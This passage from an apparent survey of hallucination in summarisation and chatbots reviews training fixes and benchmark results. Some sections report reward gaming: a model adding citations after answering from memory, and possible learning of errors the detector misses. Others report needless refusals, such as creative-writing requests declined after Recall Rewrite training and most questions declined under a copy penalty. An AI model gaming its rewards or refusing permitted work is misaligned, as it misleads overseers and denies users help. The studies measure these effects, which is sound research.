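The guarantee weakens quickly as *c* grows. For Gigaword, Kang and Hashimoto set *c* to 0.6, which taken literally means dropping 60% of the headlines. The last two terms then add up to 1.56, which makes the bound uninformative because the distance can't exceed 1. Even when *c* is 0.4, they add up to 0.96. The proposition also concerns closeness to the original references, including the noisy ones, so it can't guarantee faithfulness.

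The experimental results are more encouraging. Crowdworkers rated how much of each headline's information the article contained, with higher scores meaning more:

| Source of the headlines | Average score |
|---|---|
| Loss truncation with rejection sampling | 3.79 |
| Journalists | 3.63 |
| Log loss with beam search | 3.51 |
| Log loss with plain sampling | 2.96 |

The top score comes from combining truncation with rejection sampling. In rejection sampling, the truncated model generates many headlines for an article, and the program picks one at random from the tenth with the highest probability under the model. Kang and Hashimoto did not report a factual score for truncation alone, or for the ordinary model with rejection sampling, so the contribution of truncation is unclear. Rejection sampling also cut the diversity score of the truncated model's headlines from 0.88 to 0.12. Plain sampling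 from the ordinary model scored 0.98.

### When high loss doesn't mean noise

Flores and Cohan found that noisy and clean references often have similar losses. They tested truncation on five datasets, along with a finer version that uses only the loss on names, dates, numbers and medical conditions to decide which examples to drop. The table gives the percentage of outputs that contain at least one such item not found in the source. MedEasi and ASSET are sets of simplified sentences, and the last column shows a simple form of cleaning for comparison.

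| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Loss truncation | Finer truncation | Unsupported sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 69.3 | 42.7 | 20.6 | 42.1 |
| MedEasi | 35.7 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| ASSET | 17.0 | 14.2 | 6.9 | 12.8 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 68.1 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 32.0 |
| XSum | 76.9 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 70.0 |

Loss truncation helped on every dataset, but only slightly on XSum. The absolute hallucination rates are probably overestimates, because the same check flagged 74 of 100 CNN/Daily Mail references, most of which crowdworkers in another study had judged faithful.

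The finer version did better on Cochrane and ASSET and worse on the other three datasets. Flores and Cohan suggest that those three are noisier because they come from the web, but Cochrane's references (68 of 100 flagged) are nearly as noisy as CNN/Daily Mail's. The two versions also used different cutoffs on three of the datasets, which may account for some of the difference in results. The improvement on Cochrane came with a drop in ROUGE from 37.6 to 21.8. In one sample, the ordinary model invented a date for the evidence. The finer version left the date out but described a comparison between "amnioinfusion" and "no amnioticinfusion".

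Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Error Norm Truncation*, object that a correct token can also have high loss, either because many other words would fit equally well or because the model hasn't yet learned enough. They propose dropping a token only when the model gives a different one high probability. Their measure, the error norm, is the length of the difference between the model's probability vector and a vector with 1 for the reference token and 0 for every other token.

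Suppose the model gives the reference's token a probability of 0.05, for a log loss of 3.0. If 19 other tokens have a probability of 0.05 each, the error norm is 0.97. If a single other token has 0.95, the error norm is 1.34. Loss truncation treats the two cases alike because their loss is the same, while an error norm cutoff between 0.97 and 1.34 removes only the second.

The error norm separated unsupported words from the rest more clearly than loss did on the 300 Gigaword headlines that Kang and Hashimoto had labelled. In a translation test that removed 60% of the sentence pairs, choosing which pairs to remove by error norm instead of loss gave a BLEU score 0.88 points higher.

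However, the measure misses the kind of noise that matters most here. In the earlier news agency example, a trained model gives each day of the week a probability of 1/7 after "on". The error norm of the true day is then only 0.93, so a rule that spares words with many plausible alternatives also spares an unsupported weekday.

### Labelling references by their noise

Dropping examples also discards whatever they contain that is useful. Fillippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, keeps all of them and tells the model how noisy each one is:

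1. Score the noise in every training pair.
2. Divide the pairs into five equal groups by score and put a tag for the group in front of each source.
3. Train the model as usual on the tagged pairs, so that it learns what kind of reference goes with each tag.
4. When the model is in use, always supply the tag of the cleanest group.

Such tags are called control codes. Filippova tried two ways of scoring the noise. The simpler one is the share of the reference's words that don't occur in the source. The other compares two models trained on the same references, one with the source and one without. The score is the number of tokens that the model with the source predicted wrongly and the other model gave a higher probability, divided by the length of the reference. If the source mentions only a man's profession, for example, the model with the source should give a high probability to the profession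 coming next, and so a low one to an unsupported "French".

The second score, which compares models, allows for facts that can be inferred from the table. One WikiBio reference calls Ozren Nedoklan "a yugoslav footballer and manager", but his table has no entry for occupation. Word overlap rates the reference as noisy, while the second score gives it zero noise, since the table lists his clubs and his years as a manager. The second score also misses "yugoslav", which the table doesn't mention.

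Three people rated each of 200 outputs per system. "Coverage" is the average number of table entries that a sentence expresses.

| System | Fully faithful | Fully or mostly faithful | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51% | 67% | 4.5 |
| Tags from word overlap | 76% | 82% | 4.3 |
| Tags from comparing two models | 66% | 80% | 4.5 |
| *Sticking to the Facts* | 68% | 92% | 4.1 |

Tags from the two models improved faithfulness without reducing coverage. Training only on the cleanest fifth of the pairs worked much less well. PARENT recall was 37.7, against 42.0 for ordinary training, so the model evidently learned something useful from the noisy pairs.

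Control codes can only steer a model toward the cleanest references in its dataset. If nearly every reference adds information that isn't in the source, the cleanest fifth will too. The codes can also encourage unwanted behavior. For example, the dialogue model CTRL often copied the passage when given codes for supported replies.

### Choosing words that depend on the source

Developers can also intervene when the model picks its words. *Sticking to the Facts*, the last system in the table, pushes the model to attend to its input at every step. It had the highest share of sentences that were at least mostly faithful, but it conveyed the least information from its input. It also requires substantial changes to the model.

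A simpler method compares the model's predictions with and without the source. It scores each possible next word *w* as

score(w) = log p(w | source, words so far) − λ log p(w | words so far)

The second term penalises words that would be likely regardless of the source, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Van der Poel and colleagues had linked unsupported words to high entropy, so they apply the penalty only where the model is uncertain. On XSum, this made unsupported words less probable and left ROUGE about the same.

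Suppose an article reports rain in Leeds, and the model has written "Rain expected in". These invented probabilities show the effect with λ = 0.5:

| Next word | Probability with the article | Probability without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.46 |
| Leeds | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.75 |

Ordinary greedy decoding picks London, while the adjusted score favours Leeds.

The method works only when the source makes a supported alternative more likely. It would not fix the weekday example, where the probabilities of "on", of stopping and of each day are the same with and without the article, so "on" still ranks above stopping for any λ below 1. Dependence on the source is also different from support, as the year of the mayoral election showed.

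### Training on a better and a worse version

Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of a reference but doesn't specifically lower the probability of bad phrases. Preference training does this by showing the model a better and a worse output for the same source. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used it to train a model not to mention earlier scans it had never received when writing X-ray reports.

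They took about 20,000 reports containing the string "compar" and had GPT-4 sort each line. It kept lines that made no comparison, rewrote lines that also described the current image, and deleted the rest. "Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present", for example, while "Cardiac size is unchanged" disappeared. The edited report *w* was the better version and the original *l* the worse one. The loss for each pair is

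−log σ(β × [log (p(w | x) / q(w | x)) − log (p(l | x) / q(l | x))])

*p* is the model in training, *q* is a frozen copy of it from before this stage, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, here 0.1, scales the changes from the frozen copy. The loss falls when the edited report gains probability relative to the original.

Most lines are the same in both versions, so the researchers also tried giving them half weight or none. They counted lines containing any of 43 terms that suggest a comparison, in reports for 1,383 test cases:

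| Training | Lines per report that mention earlier scans | Reports with such a line |
|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 1.34 | 51.6% |
| Plain fine-tuning on edited reports | 1.28 | 56.0% |
| Preference training, shared lines at full weight | 0.42 | 27.4% |
| Preference training, shared lines at half weight | 0.28 | 20.9% |
| Preference training, shared lines ignored | 0.39 | 25.2% |

Preference training reduced the mentions by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8, while plain fine-tuning on the edited reports hardly changed their number. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data alone can't reduce these hallucinations. But GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of the mentions from the edited reports. The same search still found 23,169 such lines in the 19,806 edited training reports, or 1.17 per report. The fine-tuned model wrote 1.28 per report, roughly the same rate as its references, as one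 would expect from training with log loss.

The result therefore doesn't contradict the experiments with cleaner references, but it does show an advantage of preference training when cleaning is incomplete. A mention that GPT-4 missed appears in both versions of a report, so its effects largely cancel out, and the model learns mainly from the mentions that GPT-4 caught.

Automatic measures of clinical accuracy changed little after preference training but improved clearly after plain fine-tuning. When radiologists checked reports for 33 cases, they found a clinically significant error in 64% of the original model's reports and 85% of those from the half-weight version, which had the fewest mentions of earlier scans. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to judge the method only by the error it targets.

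### Rewarding supported text

Reinforcement learning can train a model without references. The model generates several outputs for the same source, a program scores them, and training makes those with above-average scores more probable. The result depends on how the program scores outputs.

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its supporting text worse. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a model that searches medical sources, lists its evidence and answers a question. After training on correctness alone, its accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of its claims that lacked a supporting citation rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. The model had learned to answer from memory and add citations afterwards. When they rewarded a correct answer only if the cited evidence supported every claim, unsupported claims fell to 4.7% and accuracy was 75.1%. *Stop Rewarding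 Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports the same side effect of answer-only rewards in small reasoning models.

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on questions with a single correct answer, because summaries have no such answer to check. They took facts from the database Wikidata and had GPT-4o write passages and questions around them. Some passages deliberately contained false facts, so the model could be right only by following the passage. The model wrote a long answer and then a short one. It earned one reward if the short answer was correct, and another if it could find the correct answer from its long answer alone.

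Although the 10,000 training examples contained no summaries, the share of Llama-3-8B's XSum summaries in which a detector found nothing unsupported rose from 64.2% to 74.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples instead lowered the share to 62.2%. However, a long answer that contains the right fact can still receive full credit when the material around it is unsupported.

In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) rewarded faithfulness directly, using a model they had trained to find unsupported passages. The first two score columns below come from a separate benchmark of difficult requests.

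| Reward for Qwen3-4B | Creative writing score | General score | Summaries with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.95 | 11.16 | 7.34% |
| Faithfulness only | 9.74 | 5.29 | 0.72% |
| Writing quality only | 43.35 | 11.45 | 24.31% |
| Writing quality counts only if the output passes as faithful | 27.54 | 12.35 | 1.08% |

Rewarding faithfulness alone nearly eliminated detected hallucinations, but it roughly halved the other two scores and shortened the summaries. The method in the last row avoids most of this loss. Its results also depend on the order of training, which moved gradually from creative writing to tasks with a source. When the researchers reversed the order, the hallucination rate was 9.64%, higher than before training.

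The same model provided the rewards and measured the hallucination rates. In a test on human-labelled summaries, it detected only 61% of those with hallucinations. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from the trained model learning to make errors that this detector misses.

### The pull towards copying

Copying a source is the easiest way to write something it supports. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) found that, among several ways of summarising retrieved documents, extracting sentences gave the most faithful summaries, while free wording gave the highest ROUGE-L. A model can therefore become more faithful by using its source better, or only by rewording it less.

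Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, compare copied sentences with the rest in answers that models write from retrieved passages. They count a word as copied if it belongs to a run of at least five words that also appears in the passages, and a sentence as copied if at least half its words are copied. In RAGTruth's human-labelled answers, 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of the others contained unsupported content.

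If *k* is the share of sentences that a model copies, and *a* and *b* are the support rates of its own sentences and its copied ones, the overall support rate is

a + k × (b − a)

With the RAGTruth figures, raising the share of copied text from 30% to 70% lifts overall support from 91% to 95%, even if the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

Penalising copying doesn't solve the problem, because a model can also avoid errors by writing less, refusing to answer, or writing empty sentences. Pham and colleagues call a sentence empty if the question alone supports it, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. They trained Qwen3.5-9B in several ways to increase the share of supported sentences. The last column shows how often its answers contained the expected facts.

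| Training | Supported | Words copied | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward for support | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Same, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Same, with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
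| Preference training | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

Every method raised the support score but also made the answers shorter and less informative. The penalty for copying worked as intended, but the model then declined most questions.

Their own method gives credit to a sentence only if the passages support it, the question alone doesn't, and the model didn't copy it. It also scores each sentence separately, so a copied sentence gains nothing from appearing in a good answer. Across four models and five sets of questions, the error rate of the models' own sentences fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. The models also copied less and refused less often. When people checked one model's sentences, they found 33.2% unsupported before training and 24.8% after.

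Refusing less often was not always an improvement, because the trained models also answered more of the questions that the passages couldn't answer. On those questions, a language-model judge preferred the original model's refusals. A close paraphrase still counts as the model's own writing, though the trained models produced fewer close paraphrases in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Pham and colleagues point out that a plain reward for support already produces exact quotations for uses where readers prefer them.

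## Chatbots trained on answers that exceed their knowledge

People often ask a chatbot a question without giving it a source to answer from. In this closed-book setting, the model can use only what it has stored in its parameters, mostly during pretraining. But its developers fine-tune it on answers somebody else wrote, and the writer may have known things the model doesn't.

Suppose a training question asks who founded a small company, and the reference answer gives a name that never appeared in pretraining. The model's stored knowledge plays the role of the source here, so the name is like the year that a BBC journalist added from memory. Training makes the model more likely to produce either one. The model may learn the fact, but it may also learn to name a founder confidently even when it has no information about the company.

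### Answering as a habit

In 2023 the AI researchers John Schulman and Yoav Goldberg both suggested that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts might teach models to make things up. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) calls this the behavioural account. On this account, fine-tuning rewards an answer to every training question, so the model learns to answer whether or not it knows the answer.

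Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the idea in a controlled experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They started from PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model without instruction tuning, and used short questions based on Wikidata, such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out which answers the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of examples in the prompt, each time recording the model's most probable answer and 16 sampled ones. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct, and 36% of the questions met this criterion.

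They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. After five to ten passes through the data, when its accuracy on separate questions was highest, it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Leaving out the unknown examples made almost no difference at that point. After 50 passes the model had learned everything in the set, and the unknown examples had become harmful. A linear equation describes its accuracy on new questions well (R² = 0.86):

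accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned so far, and accuracy is a percentage. The worst results came from a training set with only unknown facts. On questions that the original model had always answered correctly, accuracy was 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes.

Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on seven kinds of question absent from the training set, though by less (a coefficient of −3.0). For example, learning where obscure places are could make the model worse at naming founders. Gekhman and colleagues infer that the model learns a general behaviour of giving answers that have no basis in its knowledge.

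They also tried replacing the unknown answers, which made up half of one training set, with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model then answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right. Compared with when it answered everything, wrong answers fell from about 57 to 22 per 100 questions, but right answers also fell, from about 43 to 36.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what models output when they guess. Their explanation resembles the earlier weekday example. A model that can't connect a question with its answer can still reduce its loss by learning which answers are common for unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues call the resulting answer a "blind guess" and expect the model to give it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

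To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. For familiar questions, the correct answers were spread evenly across A to D. For unfamiliar ones, the correct answer was B half the time and C the other half. The less familiar a test question was, the more the model's probabilities shifted towards B and C.

A similar test used trivia questions. When the unfamiliar training questions were labeled "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often as the test questions became less familiar. Another model was trained with just as many "I don't know" labels, but they were not reserved for unfamiliar questions, and its refusals did not depend on familiarity. Simply including enough refusals in the training data is therefore not sufficient, because the model needs to see them on the questions it can't answer.

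Rewards can have the same effect as labels. In a reinforcement learning experiment, a right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options averaged −1.75 points (0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3). The model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions when declining also lost 3 points, but learned to decline them when declining scored 0.

### Training answers with known and unknown claims

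These experiments used answers with a single fact or a single letter. A chatbot's answer often makes a dozen claims, of which the model may know some and not others. Becker and colleagues therefore sort training answers claim by claim, with a method they call Recall Rewrite:

1. GPT-5-mini splits an answer into claims and writes five questions about each claim that requires knowledge.
2. The pretrained model answers each question twice.
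3. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get an answer that entails it and at most two get an answer that contradicts it.
4. GPT-5-mini rewrites the answer without the unknown claims. If too little is left, it writes a refusal.

They applied this to 3,468 crowd-written answers and the small model Qwen3-4B, which could recall about 79% of the claims that require knowledge. This produced knowledge-aligned training data, or answers limited to what the model can recall.

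Their most informative experiment varied the share of known claims in the training answers. Every version of the training data had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. They then asked each fine-tuned model for biographies of 500 people. In the next table, "supported" claims are those supported by the person's Wikipedia page.

| Known claims in training answers | Claims per training answer | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
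|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The 50% model did no better than the 0% model. If each unknown claim did a little harm, the 50% model should have scored about midway between the other two. A second test with 500 more varied subjects showed the same pattern, with shares of 84.7%, 78.7% and 79.0%.

The refusals suggest a reason. All three training sets contained 302 of them, yet the number of biographies the model refused to write fell from 214 to 13 to 4. In the 100% set, the answers contain only known claims, and the refusals are for prompts that had too few known claims left. The model can learn from this contrast to say what it knows and otherwise decline. In the 50% set, half the factual claims in the answers are unknown, so a lack of knowledge no longer distinguishes the prompts that get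 a refusal. Kang and colleagues' control set also lacked this contrast, and its refusals didn't depend on familiarity either.

On this reading, half-known answers cause nearly all the harm because almost all of them already go beyond what the model knows. Gekhman and colleagues may have found a graded effect because each of their examples held one fact, so a set with 50% unknown facts still had many answers that the model fully knew. Becker and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also did not test any share between 50% and 100%, so it is unclear how many unknown claims a training set can contain before the model stops declining. The 0% answers were also shorter, which may have hidden some additional harm.

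### How much of the gain comes from refusing

Refusals also raise the score directly, because refused biographies don't count toward the share of supported claims. A small model's claims about obscure people are mostly false, so declining to describe them raises the average. As a rough calculation, suppose the 50% model, which made about 22 claims per biography, had refused 201 more people, as the 100% model did. If 22% of its claims about those people were supported, leaving them out would have raised its overall share from 39.5% to 51.8% with no improvement in the biographies it still wrote. That 22% is plausible for the least familiar people, so refusals could account for the whole difference.

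Another method that Becker and colleagues tested gives better evidence that unknown claims do harm apart from refusals. UNITcut deletes claims from the training answers if the pretrained model gives them a low probability. These are the biography results for five ways of preparing the same data:

| Training answers | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
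| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Written by the pretrained model itself | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Same, with additions, then checked against Wikipedia | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| UNITcut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

With UNITcut, the model made nearly a third fewer unsupported claims, while the numbers of refusals and supported claims hardly changed. It learned to leave out doubtful details, much as summarisers do after training on cleaner references. The second row shows that a model's own answers are a poor substitute for its knowledge, since many are guesses and training on them teaches the model to guess.

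Recall Rewrite has the highest share, but its model made only half as many supported claims as the original model. It also refused some requests needlessly, including 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, most of them creative writing tasks. Becker and colleagues describe its gain as a more conservative policy about when to answer.

Later training stages seem to work partly the same way. Becker and colleagues tested the published versions of the open model Olmo 3 7B from three successive stages. The share of supported claims in biographies rose from 30.7% after supervised fine-tuning to 45.7% after preference training and 51.8% after reinforcement learning. The number of refusals also rose, from 9 to 200 to 229.

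### New facts that damage old ones

Kaplan and colleagues propose a different explanation for some of these errors. When a model learns a new fact, training changes parameters that also store old ones, and some of the old facts become harder to retrieve. They call a wrong answer a hallucination only if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning.

A repeat of Gekhman and colleagues' experiment trained smaller open models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The test used other facts that the models had known before training and that were left out of the training set. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, accuracy on these held-out facts reached 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed high.

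| Training | New facts learned | Held-out known facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | none in the set | 95.8% |
| Known and unknown facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Same, changing only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Same, with self-distillation | almost as many | 91% |

Changing only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, let the model learn the question format but almost none of the new facts, so it kept nearly all of the old facts.

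Self-distillation lets the model learn new facts with much less damage. The researchers first train the model on known facts for one pass and keep a frozen copy. They then continue on all the facts with an extra penalty:

loss = log loss + KL(q ‖ p)

where q is the frozen copy's probability distribution over next tokens and p is that of the model in training. The penalty discourages changes in the model's predictions beyond those needed for the new facts. Accuracy on the held-out facts fell by only about 2 points, instead of 15. Penalties on changes to the parameters themselves worked much less well.

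To find out why accuracy on the old facts fell, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had city-like names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The models learned both kinds completely. With a million city-like names, accuracy on held-out facts fell by 39 points. With random identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points, however many facts the model learned.

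Both sets teach a model to answer questions whose answers it doesn't know, so a purely behavioural account predicts similar harm from each. Both should also do harm if the model had run out of storage. The researchers then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens in the city-like names with random ones. The similarity column below compares the pretrained model's internal representation of each kind of name with its representations of real cities, where 1 would mean they point in the same direction.

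| Names of 10,000 new places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simple model of memory shows why similarity would matter. Let the vector k(x) represent a subject such as Milan, let u(y) represent an answer such as Italy, and let the matrix W hold the stored facts. The score for answer y to a question about x is

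s(y, x) = u(y)ᵀ W k(x)

and the network gives the answer with the highest score. One training step on a new fact, with subject j and answer a, changes the score of answer y for an old subject h by approximately

η × [u(y) · (u(a) − ū)] × [k(j) · k(h)]

Here η is the step size and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions. The last bracket measures how much the two subjects' representations overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises Greece's score for Milan, because the two names have similar representations. If enough of these changes add up, Greece's score for Milan exceeds Italy's. A random identifier overlaps less with Milan, so the change is smaller.

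The risk to an old fact grows with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with it. The model therefore predicts that city-like names do more harm and that the harm increases with the number of such names. It greatly simplifies a real network, and Kaplan and colleagues use it only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related finding from earlier work, that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

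### Guessing and forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues present their results as evidence against the behavioural account, but they count errors only on facts that the model knew before fine-tuning. The account is mainly about questions the model has to guess at, such as the birthplace of an unfamiliar politician, and their figures would not include an invented answer to one of these.

Becker and colleagues count every false claim in a biography, including claims about facts the model could state correctly before fine-tuning. Their results therefore combine guessing with any forgetting that fine-tuning caused. But forgetting alone doesn't explain why the same number of training refusals led to 214 refused biographies in one case and 4 in another.

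The two accounts are compatible, because a model can both forget facts and learn to answer questions beyond its knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues' results fit both. The fall from 95.6% to 55.8% was on facts the model had known, which is the failure Kaplan and colleagues later studied, although Gekhman and colleagues explained it as learned behaviour. Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know" helps on either account, because the model stores fewer new facts and is also trained to decline to answer.

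Forgetting may be the smaller problem in ordinary fine-tuning. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the 1.5B model on 15,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, its accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below the highest level in any run, but only 2.6 points below its starting level. In Becker and colleagues' tests, 64% of the claims in biographies were unsupported after ordinary fine-tuning. The two studies used different models and measures, but a loss of a few points is unlikely to explain most of the unsupported claims.

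Self-distillation protects facts the model already has, but it gives the model no examples of declining a question, because the frozen copy has learned to answer every question in its training set. It might therefore leave guessing about unfamiliar people unchanged, though Kaplan and colleagues did not test this. Knowledge-aligned answers should reduce both forgetting and guessing, since they teach few new facts and don't reward guesses, but Becker and colleagues did not measure forgetting separately. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta has already used this idea, keeping Llama 3's instruction examples in line with what the model had learned in pretraining.

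### Errors that clean training answers don't prevent

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces some errors even if every text is accurate. Their example is birthdays, which follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Removing unknown claims from the fine-tuning answers wouldn't teach the model these birthdays, but it could make the model more likely to decline to answer.

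Kalai and colleagues also blame the way developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining, so developers who select models by these scores will favour those that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it must be to answer. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.75.

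### Closed-book rates in late 2026

The company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, models answer them without tools such as web search, and GPT-5.6 Luna grades each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

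Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

This formula excludes correct answers. A rate of 60% means that when the model didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 60% of the time and a partial answer or none the rest of the time. It doesn't mean that 60% of all the model's answers were false.

The lowest rates on that page are 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. The page predates OpenAI's latest models. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at their highest effort settings. Yet Astra answered more questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2.

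A separate net score, from −100 to 100, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. If it is simply the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the published figures for two models imply these approximate results:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

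Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than Carbon but more than four times as many wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user. A guess raises the expected net score if it is more than 50% likely to be right. In medicine, the threshold for answering should usually be higher.

A model can also get a low rate by knowing little and declining to answer almost every question. On the older questions, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page lists the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. These rates also probably overstate how often the models go wrong in ordinary use, since Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and many chatbots can search the web.

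Models have nevertheless improved a lot in knowledge and willingness to decline, taken together. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, the highest net score was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus. A year later, Carbon scored 54 on a harder set of questions.

### Where the comparison with noisy references fails

Researchers have to infer what a model knows from its answers, which may change with the wording of the question. They can't inspect its stored knowledge directly, as they can read an XSum article and see that it doesn't give the year stated in its reference. Gekhman and colleagues needed 170 answers per question to sort facts by how well the model knew them, and Becker and colleagues acknowledge that dividing facts into known and unknown ignores partial knowledge.

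Gekhman and colleagues got the best results by training a model on facts that it got right with some prompts but not others. At the best stopping point, training on these facts gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for facts that the model always got right. Limiting the training data to the facts a model knows best can therefore lower its accuracy.

One team can clean a summarization dataset for everyone, because a noisy summary goes beyond its article no matter which model trains on it. But a chatbot answer may be within one model's knowledge and beyond another's, so developers would have to repeat the sorting for each new model. Becker and colleagues say their method is too expensive for large training sets.

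Fine-tuning changes a model's stored knowledge, whereas training a summariser on an article leaves the article unchanged. After enough passes over the training data, the model can learn a fact it lacked, and learning it can damage its knowledge of other facts. Stored knowledge can also be false, so an answer can match it and still be wrong.

A summariser can usually write something faithful about its article, even if only a sentence. A chatbot that knows nothing about a person has to decline to answer, so refusals account for much of the improvement in the closed-book experiments. Developers can avoid these refusals by giving the chatbot a document or letting it search for one. Becker and colleagues consider retrieval and continued pretraining better ways to supply new facts than fine-tuning. Retrieval gives the model a source again, but the model can still misstate that source or add to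 it.

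## What unsupported content does to trust in safety-critical work

When a chatbot answers from retrieved documents, or a program drafts a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation, someone has to decide whether to rely on the result. In medicine, this is usually a clinician with a few minutes to read the draft before it enters the patient's record. Whether the clinician should trust the draft depends on how often such drafts contain unsupported statements and whether a busy reader can find them.

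### The cost of checking an addition

A reader has to search the whole source to show that a statement has no support, while a single passage can show that it does. Misstatements are easier to check because each one distorts a particular passage. If a draft has a patient coughing for three weeks instead of three days, the reader can compare it with the line about the cough. If the draft adds "no known allergies" and the source never mentions allergies, the reader has to read the whole source to find that out.

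Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had GPT-4 write notes from simulated consultations. The average transcript had 110 sentences and the average note had 29. A reader who doubts one line of a note may have to read the whole transcript to confirm that it is unsupported. One careful reading is enough to check the whole note, but a doctor who does this for every patient loses much of the time the draft was supposed to save.

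A doctor who was in the room can instead check a note from memory. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) studied a pilot of an AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Doctors assessed the drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit. By then they may have seen several other patients, and a doctor who usually asks about allergies could easily misremember asking this patient too.

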